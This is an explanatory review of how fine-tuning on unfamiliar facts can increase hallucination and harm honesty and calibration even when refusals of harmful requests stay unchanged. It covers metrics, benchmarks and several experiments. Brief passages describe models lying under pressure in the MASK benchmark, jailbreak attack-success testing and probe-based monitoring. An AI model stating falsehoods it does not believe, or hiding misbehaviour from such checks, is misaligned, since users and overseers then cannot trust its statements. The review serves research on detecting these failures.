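# Loss of honesty and calibration in fine-tuned language models that still refuse harmful requests

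## What are refusal, honesty and calibration, and how is each measured?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually to suit it to a particular task or style of answer. It can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. A fine-tuned model may make more false statements, say "I don't know" less often, or express confidence that no longer matches how often it is right. It may still refuse harmful requests as reliably as before, so developers who test only for refusals may release it without noticing these changes.

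Suppose a firm fine-tunes an assistant on its own support transcripts. When a tester asks how to make a nerve agent, the assistant declines. When the tester asks which school a minor nineteenth-century botanist attended, it confidently names the wrong one, though before the fine-tuning it said that it did not know. The assistant would still get full marks on a refusal test, because such tests contain only harmful requests.

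### Fine-tuning and two ways to limit its side effects

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example prompts with the answers it should give, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. SFT does this whether or not the model could have produced the answers beforehand, which is one reason unfamiliar facts in the data can increase hallucination. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less computation, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update that is added to them. LoRA may also have fewer side effects. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how models decline to answer, describes earlier experiments in which fully fine-tuned models declined too often and forgot general skills, while LoRA reduced both problems.

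Replay means mixing examples of earlier behaviour into the new training data. Developers may use stored examples or have the model generate them before training starts. A developer who wants to keep refusals would add harmful requests paired with refusals.

Regularization is a penalty or constraint that keeps the weights, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) or the outputs close to those of an earlier model. For example, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains a LoRA update with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the base model's word probabilities and the new model's. Researchers also call this self-distillation because the reference is an earlier copy of the same model. The study applies this penalty to a fixed pool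 of ordinary instruction-following exchanges. Replay and output penalties directly protect the model's behavior only on the prompts someone has chosen.

### Four behaviours and one overworked word

*Refusal* is declining a request because it is harmful, and *over-refusal* is declining a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one. *Abstention* is saying that one does not know or that a question cannot be answered. *Truthfulness* is how closely a model's statements agree with the facts. *Honesty* is how closely a model's statements agree with what it internally represents as true or as unknown. A *hallucination* is a false answer given as fact.

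A model can be untruthful but honest, as when it learned a wrong birth date and repeats it. It is dishonest if it represents the right date internally but gives another because the prompt rewards it. The assistant's answer about the botanist's school could be either kind of failure. The answer is dishonest in this technical sense if the assistant still has an internal signal that it lacks the information. If fine-tuning removed that signal, the assistant is merely mistaken.

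Because of that ambiguity, researchers split honesty into two parts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, found many competing definitions and settled on requiring both self-knowledge, which is recognizing what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying that knowledge faithfully. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) applies the same split to fine-tuning and concludes that the damage is in self-expression. If that is right, repair should be fairly easy, since the model still has the knowledge and only fails to report it faithfully.

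Some papers use "refusal" for declining to answer because of potential harm and also for declining because the answer is unknown. Wen and colleagues define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and include declining over potential harm. A grading rubric in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) counts a message as a refusal whether it cites a safety setting or explains that the model doesn't know the answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a "refusal rate" on questions that have no answer. Other papers separate the two. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the instructions for an automated judge of harmful tasks don't count a response as a refusal if it declines because of incomplete information or technical faults. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts refusals for safety reasons separately from those for lack of information,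 using a language model as judge that agreed with human annotators 85% of the time.

A claim that "refusal rates held steady after fine-tuning" could mean that a model declines harmful requests as often as before, or that it admits ignorance as often as before. From here on, this report calls the first refusal and the second abstention, whatever word the original paper used.

The two behaviours share some internal mechanisms. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has a question about something fictional or unsupported, a request about a real but sensitive target, and an innocuous, answerable version of each. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations on the answerable prompt from those on the prompt it should decline. The two resulting directions were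 largely the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best-aligned layer across six models (1 would mean identical directions).

The overlap is stronger in one direction, however. A simple classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from their twins also separated unanswerable prompts from theirs with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable prompts reached only 58 to 63% on the harmful ones, where guessing gives 50%. This is some reason to expect that changing one behaviour could affect the other. But Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models already behaved as intended, so the result doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning weakens abstention but not refusal.

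### Calibration, with numbers

A model is calibrated if answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A single question has only one outcome, so researchers check calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, as *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) explains.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over the groups, weighted by their size. With *N* answers sorted into *M* groups, where group *m* is *B*<sub>m</sub>:

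$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c*<sub>i</sub> in each answer and its outcome *o*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gives every answer 60% confidence, all ten fall in one group, confidence equals accuracy, and ECE is 0. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. If it gives the same ten answers at 90% confidence, ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 and the Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. The Brier score rises by 0.09, which is the square of the 0.30 gap between confidence and accuracy.

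| Confidence in the ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on all | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 60% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

If fine-tuning moved a model from the top row to the middle one, its answers would not change. Accuracy would stay at 60% and the refusal rate would stay the same, so neither test would detect the shift. But users would find it much harder to decide which answers to double-check.

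The bottom row shows why ECE alone can mislead. That model has a worse ECE than the one in the top row but is far more useful, because its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. ECE and AUROC can change independently. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), rescaling a model's confidence with a single fitted number (temperature scaling) improves ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a system that guesses at random between two options, reports 50% confidence every time, and has a perfect ECE.

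ECE also depends on how wide the groups are, and some papers square the gaps. Comparing ECE before and after fine-tuning within one study is therefore safer than comparing it between studies.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

All of this presupposes a number for the model's confidence, and there are several ways to get one.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the word fragments it writes one at a time. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. It also tries a variant that shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probability of "True" with that of "False". A known weakness of token probabilities on free-form answers is that a model may spread its probability over several wordings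 of a fact even when it has high confidence in that fact.

Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's sampling, and takes the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. Tian and colleagues used ten samples per question and a language model to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) finds that 10 to 20 samples give stable estimates. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has 100% confidence by this measure.

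The third way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, prompts the model for its best guess and a percentage. Stated percentages are easy to collect but can add little information beyond the answer itself. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used an adapted version of that prompt and found that models from several families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. Their stated confidence dropped to near zero almost only when they had already said in words that they did not know.

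The same model can appear better or worse calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured. Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.14 for ChatGPT on trivia questions when they used agreement among samples, and 0.07 when they used stated percentages. For Claude 1 on science exam questions, agreement gave the lower error, 0.22 against 0.27 for stated percentages. These models date from 2023 and the values are out of date, but the two methods can still give different results. Fine-tuning could damage calibration by one measure and leave it intact by the other, so a study that reports only one doesn't show what happened to the other.

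### What the common tests count, and what they leave out

Tests of refusal usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as compliance. The criteria mostly don't require a response to be accurate. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of harmful behaviours, counts a response as harmful when the model clearly tries to exhibit the behaviour, even if the code it writes has errors. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts responses to 440 unsafe instructions into fulfilment and refusal. A response counts as fulfilment only if it has substantial content that helps with the request. Everything else counts as refusal, including a response that opens with "Sure" and then gives nothing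 useful, so a model can score as safe because fine-tuning has left its answers muddled.

Over-refusal sets check for the opposite fault, refusing safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate. One of the safe prompts asks for James Bond's social security number. Because the set measures willingness to answer, a made-up number would score as well as a reply that the question has no sensible answer.

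*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the most commonly used test of truthfulness. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that always said "I don't know" would score 100%. TruthfulQA therefore scores informativeness separately. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The greater limitation for fine-tuned models is that the questions target popular misconceptions. A model could start inventing biographical details, such as where a particular botanist went to school, and keep its score because there are no popular myths about them.

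Sets of unanswerable questions test abstention directly. The best known is SelfAware, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It has 1,032 questions without a definite answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, and 2,337 answerable ones. Yin and colleagues score models by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Both kinds of question are necessary because a model that abstains from everything looks ideal on the unanswerable half, which is the only half of SelfAware that *Abstain-R1* reports.

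The abstention difference deals with this by subtracting the abstention rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. If a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, the difference is 70 points. If fine-tuning lowers those rates to 40% and 5%, the difference falls to 35 points. A model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions and 85% of answerable ones abstains often, but its difference is only 5 points.

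SelfAware has two relevant weaknesses. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) objects that spotting its unanswerable questions mainly takes reading comprehension. A question about 2050 looks unanswerable regardless of what the reader knows, whereas the botanist question looks ordinary. The other weakness is that Yin and colleagues assume models know the answers to the answerable questions because Wikipedia contains them, yet in their own test GPT-4 got only 42.64% of these questions right. Abstaining on the rest would have been good behavior, but it would have lowered the model's F1 score.

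Some benchmarks try to find the boundary between what each model knows and doesn't know. Li and colleagues describe the Idk benchmark, which samples several answers to each question and treats the question as known if enough of them are correct. *BeHonest* (2024) approximates the boundary in a similar way. This approach seems clearly better for studying fine-tuning, but training may move the boundary, so researchers have to measure it again afterwards.

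*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times or more, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts that belief. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and accuracy is scored separately. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

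MASK does not count evasions as lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK, one of which asks the model to generate disinformation. A model that still refuses such requests could therefore keep part of its MASK score even if it has become less honest elsewhere. MASK does not count sincere errors as lies either. If the assistant names the same wrong school every time someone asks, MASK would class that as an inaccurate belief, and if it names a different school each time, MASK would record that it has no belief.

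## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts make a model hallucinate?

It can, and how much depends on how long the training lasts and whether the data also include familiar facts of the same kind. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question about the botanist's education with the answer "Leipzig", which is unfamiliar to the model. The model may learn only that fact, or it may also learn, more generally, to give a specific and plausible name when it doesn't know the answer.

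In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of this conjecture, which they trace to Leo Gao, John Schulman and other researchers who had raised it in the preceding years. For the test, they devised a way to tell which facts a given model had already learned, and most later studies have used their method.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

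Gekhman and colleagues used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short factual questions generated from Wikidata entries, such as who founded a company or where a person was born.

They put each question to the model after four solved examples of the same kind, a technique called few-shot prompting, and repeated this with ten random choices of examples. For each choice they recorded one greedy answer, for which the model always takes its most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question. The procedure, which they named SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), then assigns each fact to one of four categories:

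| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

When asked for the capital of Toledo District, for example, the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, so that fact is MaybeKnown. The share of facts in each category varies widely with the type of question. For PaLM 2-S, 56% of the "Which country is this place in?" facts were HighlyKnown and only 5% were Unknown. For "Where was this person educated?", the question about the botanist, 3% were HighlyKnown and 54% were Unknown.

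The "Unknown" label seems good enough for the purpose, although the scoring can reject correct answers because it requires an exact match with the reference. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. After fine-tuning, their models also got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

### Unfamiliar facts do their harm late

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts while keeping the mix of question types constant. They trained all the model's weights for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model reproduced every training answer. They also noted when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs; ending training at that point is called early stopping.

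No person or place in the test questions appeared in the training data, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the base model could answer. They used overall test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, because the training data could not help the model with questions it had never been able to answer.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the accuracy peak it had learned most of the Known examples (those in the upper three categories) and only a few of the Unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, test accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results after every epoch of every run:

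$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here *N*<sub>kn</sub> and *N*<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The estimates were 36.9 for the constant, +7.3 for Known examples and −8.3 for Unknown ones, with an *R*² of 0.86. In a training set that is half Unknown, learning all the Unknown facts should therefore lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for that mixture also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

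The *R*² probably overstates somewhat how well the straight line fits, since successive epochs of one run resemble each other and aren't independent observations. The regression alone also can't rule out that long training lowers accuracy whatever the data contain. In a separate comparison, however, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest, and accuracy barely changed between early stopping and 50 epochs.

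In the same comparison, models trained with and without the Unknown examples performed almost identically at early stopping, a result that people who cite the paper often leave out. The unfamiliar facts did almost no harm until the model learned them.

Training on one category at a time shows how bad the damage can get:

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
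|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions, all of which the base model had answered correctly under all ten prompts. But 50 epochs on the natural mixture, which has the same share of each category as the whole dataset, lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points overall and 2.5 on the HighlyKnown questions, even though more than a third of the facts were unfamiliar. That is a much milder effect than the paper's title might suggest.

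Training on unfamiliar facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of these, including who wrote a book, and found a coefficient of −3.0 for Unknown examples. Accuracy fell by up to about 6 points on these questions, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in training. For example, teaching the model where unfamiliar places are can make it worse at saying who founded a company.

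Accuracy cannot show whether the model lost the old fact or retains it but gives a different answer. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination. Because the models in the main experiments saw only definite answers during fine-tuning, they answered every question, so these results don't measure abstention.

### Answers to unknown questions copy the training answers

The answer to a question about an obscure botanist is usually something the model never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied errors on such questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that fine-tuning teaches a model a single "blind guess" for everything it hasn't learned.

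Their argument starts from what training can achieve. On a familiar example, the model can lower its training loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) by connecting the question to something it has already stored. On an unfamiliar example it has no such connection to use. It can still lower the loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the content of the question is

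$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y), s_i\bigr)$$

where *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the target answer or reward attached to example *i*, and *L* is the loss. For SFT the solution is simply the distribution of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. If the account is right, changing those answers should change what the model says about other things it doesn't know.

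Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 7B with LoRA on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained one model on unfamiliar questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, and another on unfamiliar questions whose correct answers were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

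The experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, bears more directly on honesty. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained instead. A control model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model therefore learned when to abstain because the labels matched the questions it didn't know.

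The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

Kang and colleagues present these shifts as curves, without a single effect size, but Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar relabelling on PaLM 2-S and give figures. With half the training set Unknown and relabelled "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and got 61.8% of those right. Converted to shares of all test questions, that comes to:

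| Unknown training examples labelled with | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| The true answer, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling with "I don't know" removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by 4 to 7 points. Most users would surely accept this, though the model evidently now abstains on some questions it could have answered. The model made far more false statements when trained on the true labels than when trained on "I don't know", so checking the fine-tuning data for accuracy would not have caught the problem.

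Kang and colleagues also tested longer text by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies. An automatic checker judged only 47% of the facts in the model's biographies of other people to be true. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 64%, and it raised the share of true facts in summaries of film and book plots from 45% to 80%. The reward model (a second model that scores answers) was trained on graded samples of Llama 2's own output, so it learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a yellow, furry dog, while the model with further reinforcement learning said that the work was a series of short films with puppets. These results are good evidence that a different training signal can reduce fabrication, but weaker evidence that SFT caused it, because the published comparison doesn't include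 the model before fine-tuning.

### In a small model, the damage comes first

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that the harm began before the model had learned the new facts, so early stopping may be only a partial remedy. They trained a small model (44 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables) from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. This let them control exactly which facts the model had seen.

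When asked which university a person attended, a well-calibrated model that has not seen that person in training should give each university a probability equal to its frequency in the whole population. Early in training, the model did roughly this. As it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to assign specific attributes to unfamiliar people with too much confidence. Its confidence was still generally lower for unfamiliar people than for people it had seen, so it was of some use in judging which answers to trust.

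Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this collapse, which suggests that the unfamiliar facts were the cause. Replaying the original biographies reduced the final loss and helped the model recover what it had lost, but it didn't prevent the initial collapse.

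These results conflict with those of Gekhman and colleagues more than they first appear to. With 6,142 examples in batches of 128, an epoch in the PaLM 2-S experiments has about 48 steps, so early stopping came after roughly 240 to 480 steps. Over a similar number of steps, the small model lost much of its earlier knowledge, while PaLM 2-S showed no visible harm from the unfamiliar facts. Steps aren't strictly comparable between models of different sizes and learning rates. The small model had also been trained only on biographies, and without replay its fine-tuning data contained only people who were new to it. Its results are probably best read as showing what can happen when new facts interfere directly with old ones of exactly the same form.

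### Which facts are unfamiliar matters as well as how many

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated the kinds of fact that earlier studies had mixed together. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on biographies of 2,000 of these people, and reserved half of those 2,000 for testing. This first round of training left out the other 1,000.

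Dang and colleagues then trained a baseline model to answer all four kinds of question about people it knew. For each variant, they replaced every question of one kind with the same kind of question about people the model didn't know. When the birth-year questions were replaced, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The results for the other three kinds were similar. Accuracy on the unchanged kinds of question never fell by more than 3.2 points. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions fell from 19.9% for the baseline to between 14.3% and 17.9% for the variants.

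Dang and colleagues also varied how many questions of one kind, such as birth-year questions, were about people the model didn't know. When the questions about known people stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly at first, then steeply once most of the questions were about unknown people. When they removed the questions about known people, so that every birth year in training was unfamiliar, the damage was severe even with very few unknown people. They conclude that training does more harm when all facts of one kind are unfamiliar than when a larger number of unfamiliar facts are mixed with familiar ones. Part of the difference may arise because removing the familiar questions also gives the model less practice at that kind of question.

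The pattern held across the models and training lengths that Dang and colleagues tried. The figures below are average relative drops from a baseline trained only on known facts, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts as a 50% drop.

| Model | Epochs | Same kind of question | Other kinds | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 49% | 8% | 8% |
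| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 74% | 3% | 10% |

The table shows that even a model with 32 billion parameters can be damaged. It doesn't show that damage grows with size, because the two larger models were trained at a lower learning rate and for a single epoch. The drops on real questions varied widely with the kind of unfamiliar fact, so the averages in the last column are rough.

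The Qwen2.5-1.5B results don't fit well with the view that harm comes only with learning. The model reproduced about half of the unfamiliar training answers after 3 epochs and more than 95% after 20, yet the drop in accuracy on the same kind of question was no larger. One likely reason for the difference from PaLM 2-S is how well each model had learned its old facts. Qwen had only recently learned about the invented people, and even the baseline got just 44 to 65% of the test questions right. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts that Qwen already knew, accuracy on the same kind of question fell by 37%, a smaller but still substantial drop.

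Unfamiliar facts inside reasoning problems had a narrower effect. Dang and colleagues wrote twelve reasoning tasks, including working out the tenth anniversary of someone's death. Training on that task with unfamiliar people cut accuracy on it from 67.7% to 9.1%, while accuracy on most other reasoning tasks hardly changed. On the 1,000 real questions, the baseline scored 28.6% and the twelve variants scored between 26.6% and 29.0%, differences that are hard to tell from chance.

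When the damage spread to other questions, it affected those with similar wording more than those with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues trained a model on each reasoning task using people it didn't know, then tested it on rewritten versions of the task. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording.

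### How far do these findings carry over to ordinary fine-tuning?

Closed-book questions about isolated facts are a convenient test because each answer is short and either right or wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning data, however, contain explanations, code and conversation, and one long answer may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Developers also rarely train for close to 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy, filtering out Unknown examples, still needs testing on long-form text, and that they left other tasks out of the training mixture.

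Some supporting evidence comes from outside this format. Gekhman and colleagues cite *FLAME* (2024), which compared fine-tuning on text from a pre-trained model with fine-tuning on text from a version that could look things up. The looked-up text produced the less factual model, plausibly because it contained facts the model didn't know. They also report that Meta applied the same insight to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training. More recently, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reuses SLiCK and includes experiments with Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies SFT on data matched to a model's knowledge.

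The support-transcript assistant is likely to find almost all the facts about the firm's products unfamiliar, which is the condition that did the most harm in the experiments of Dang and colleagues. But the harm fell mainly on questions of the same kind as the training facts, so answers on unrelated subjects, such as where a botanist studied, may suffer little. The copying that Kang and colleagues describe seems a greater worry. If every unfamiliar question in the transcripts comes with a confident and specific answer, the assistant may learn to answer other unfamiliar questions in the same way. LoRA would not necessarily prevent this, since Kang and colleagues used it throughout.

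It is less clear whether these results hold for larger models. PaLM 2-S and Llama 2 both date from 2023, and the largest model in the experiments of Dang and colleagues is far behind today's leading systems. Fewer public facts will be unfamiliar to a model with broader knowledge, which should reduce the problem for general knowledge but not for a firm's private records, which are new to any model. The main experiments also began with base models or a model trained from scratch, none of which had been through safety training. The results therefore show one way truthfulness can decline, but not what happens to refusals at the same time.

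Unfamiliar facts aren't the only cause of lost knowledge, so a developer who filters them all out should still expect the model to lose some familiar facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted facts with SLiCK and fine-tuned two models with LoRA on MaybeKnown facts alone, the category that had worked best for PaLM 2-S. When they sorted the facts again, 21% of those that had been HighlyKnown to Qwen2-7B had dropped to a lower category, as had 14% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of these changes are noise, because facts near a boundary can change category when researchers repeat the test, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part of them to fine-tuning.

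## Why does learning new facts damage old ones, and what prevents it?

The main cause seems to be interference, in which teaching a model a fact about one subject also changes its answers about subjects it represents similarly. The most effective remedy tested so far is a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues).

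Like Gekhman and colleagues, they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. If an assistant never knew where the botanist studied, inventing a school is not a hallucination in this sense. They study forgetting, the long-standing problem that neural networks tend to lose earlier knowledge when they train on new material.

### Known facts decline as the model learns new ones

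Kaplan and colleagues sorted questions from EntityQuestions with SLiCK and kept only the two extreme categories, which they divided into three groups:

| Group | SLiCK category | Used in training? | What accuracy on it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | HighlyKnown | Yes | Whether the model has learned the question format |
| New | Unknown | Yes | Whether it has learned new facts |
| Held-out | HighlyKnown | No | Whether it has kept its old facts |

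The known and new groups each had 8,000 questions about four kinds of fact: the country a place is in, a country's capital, the language of a creative work, and the country a creative work came from. The main results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. The model then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off only when it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost somewhat less, ending at 85 to 86%, compared with 95 to 97% after training on known facts alone.

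Facts that the model knew less securely were damaged more. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43%. Training on known facts alone mostly prevented this drop, but it reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to under 5%. Standard SFT on the full mixture left WeaklyKnown accuracy at about 14%, so removing the new facts from the training data hurt accuracy on these questions more than keeping them did.

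### Three explanations and a test that separates them

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting, which predict different patterns of damage:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Predicted damage |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit of answering | SFT rewards an answer to every question, whether or not the model knows it | Similar for any unfamiliar facts, whatever their subjects look like |
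| Limited capacity | New facts displace old ones as storage fills up | Spread widely, and greater with more new facts |
| Interference | Updates for a new subject alter the representations of similar subjects | Concentrated on old facts whose subjects resemble the new ones |

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some had names made from fragments of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. In every condition the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions, so a failure to learn can't explain the differences.

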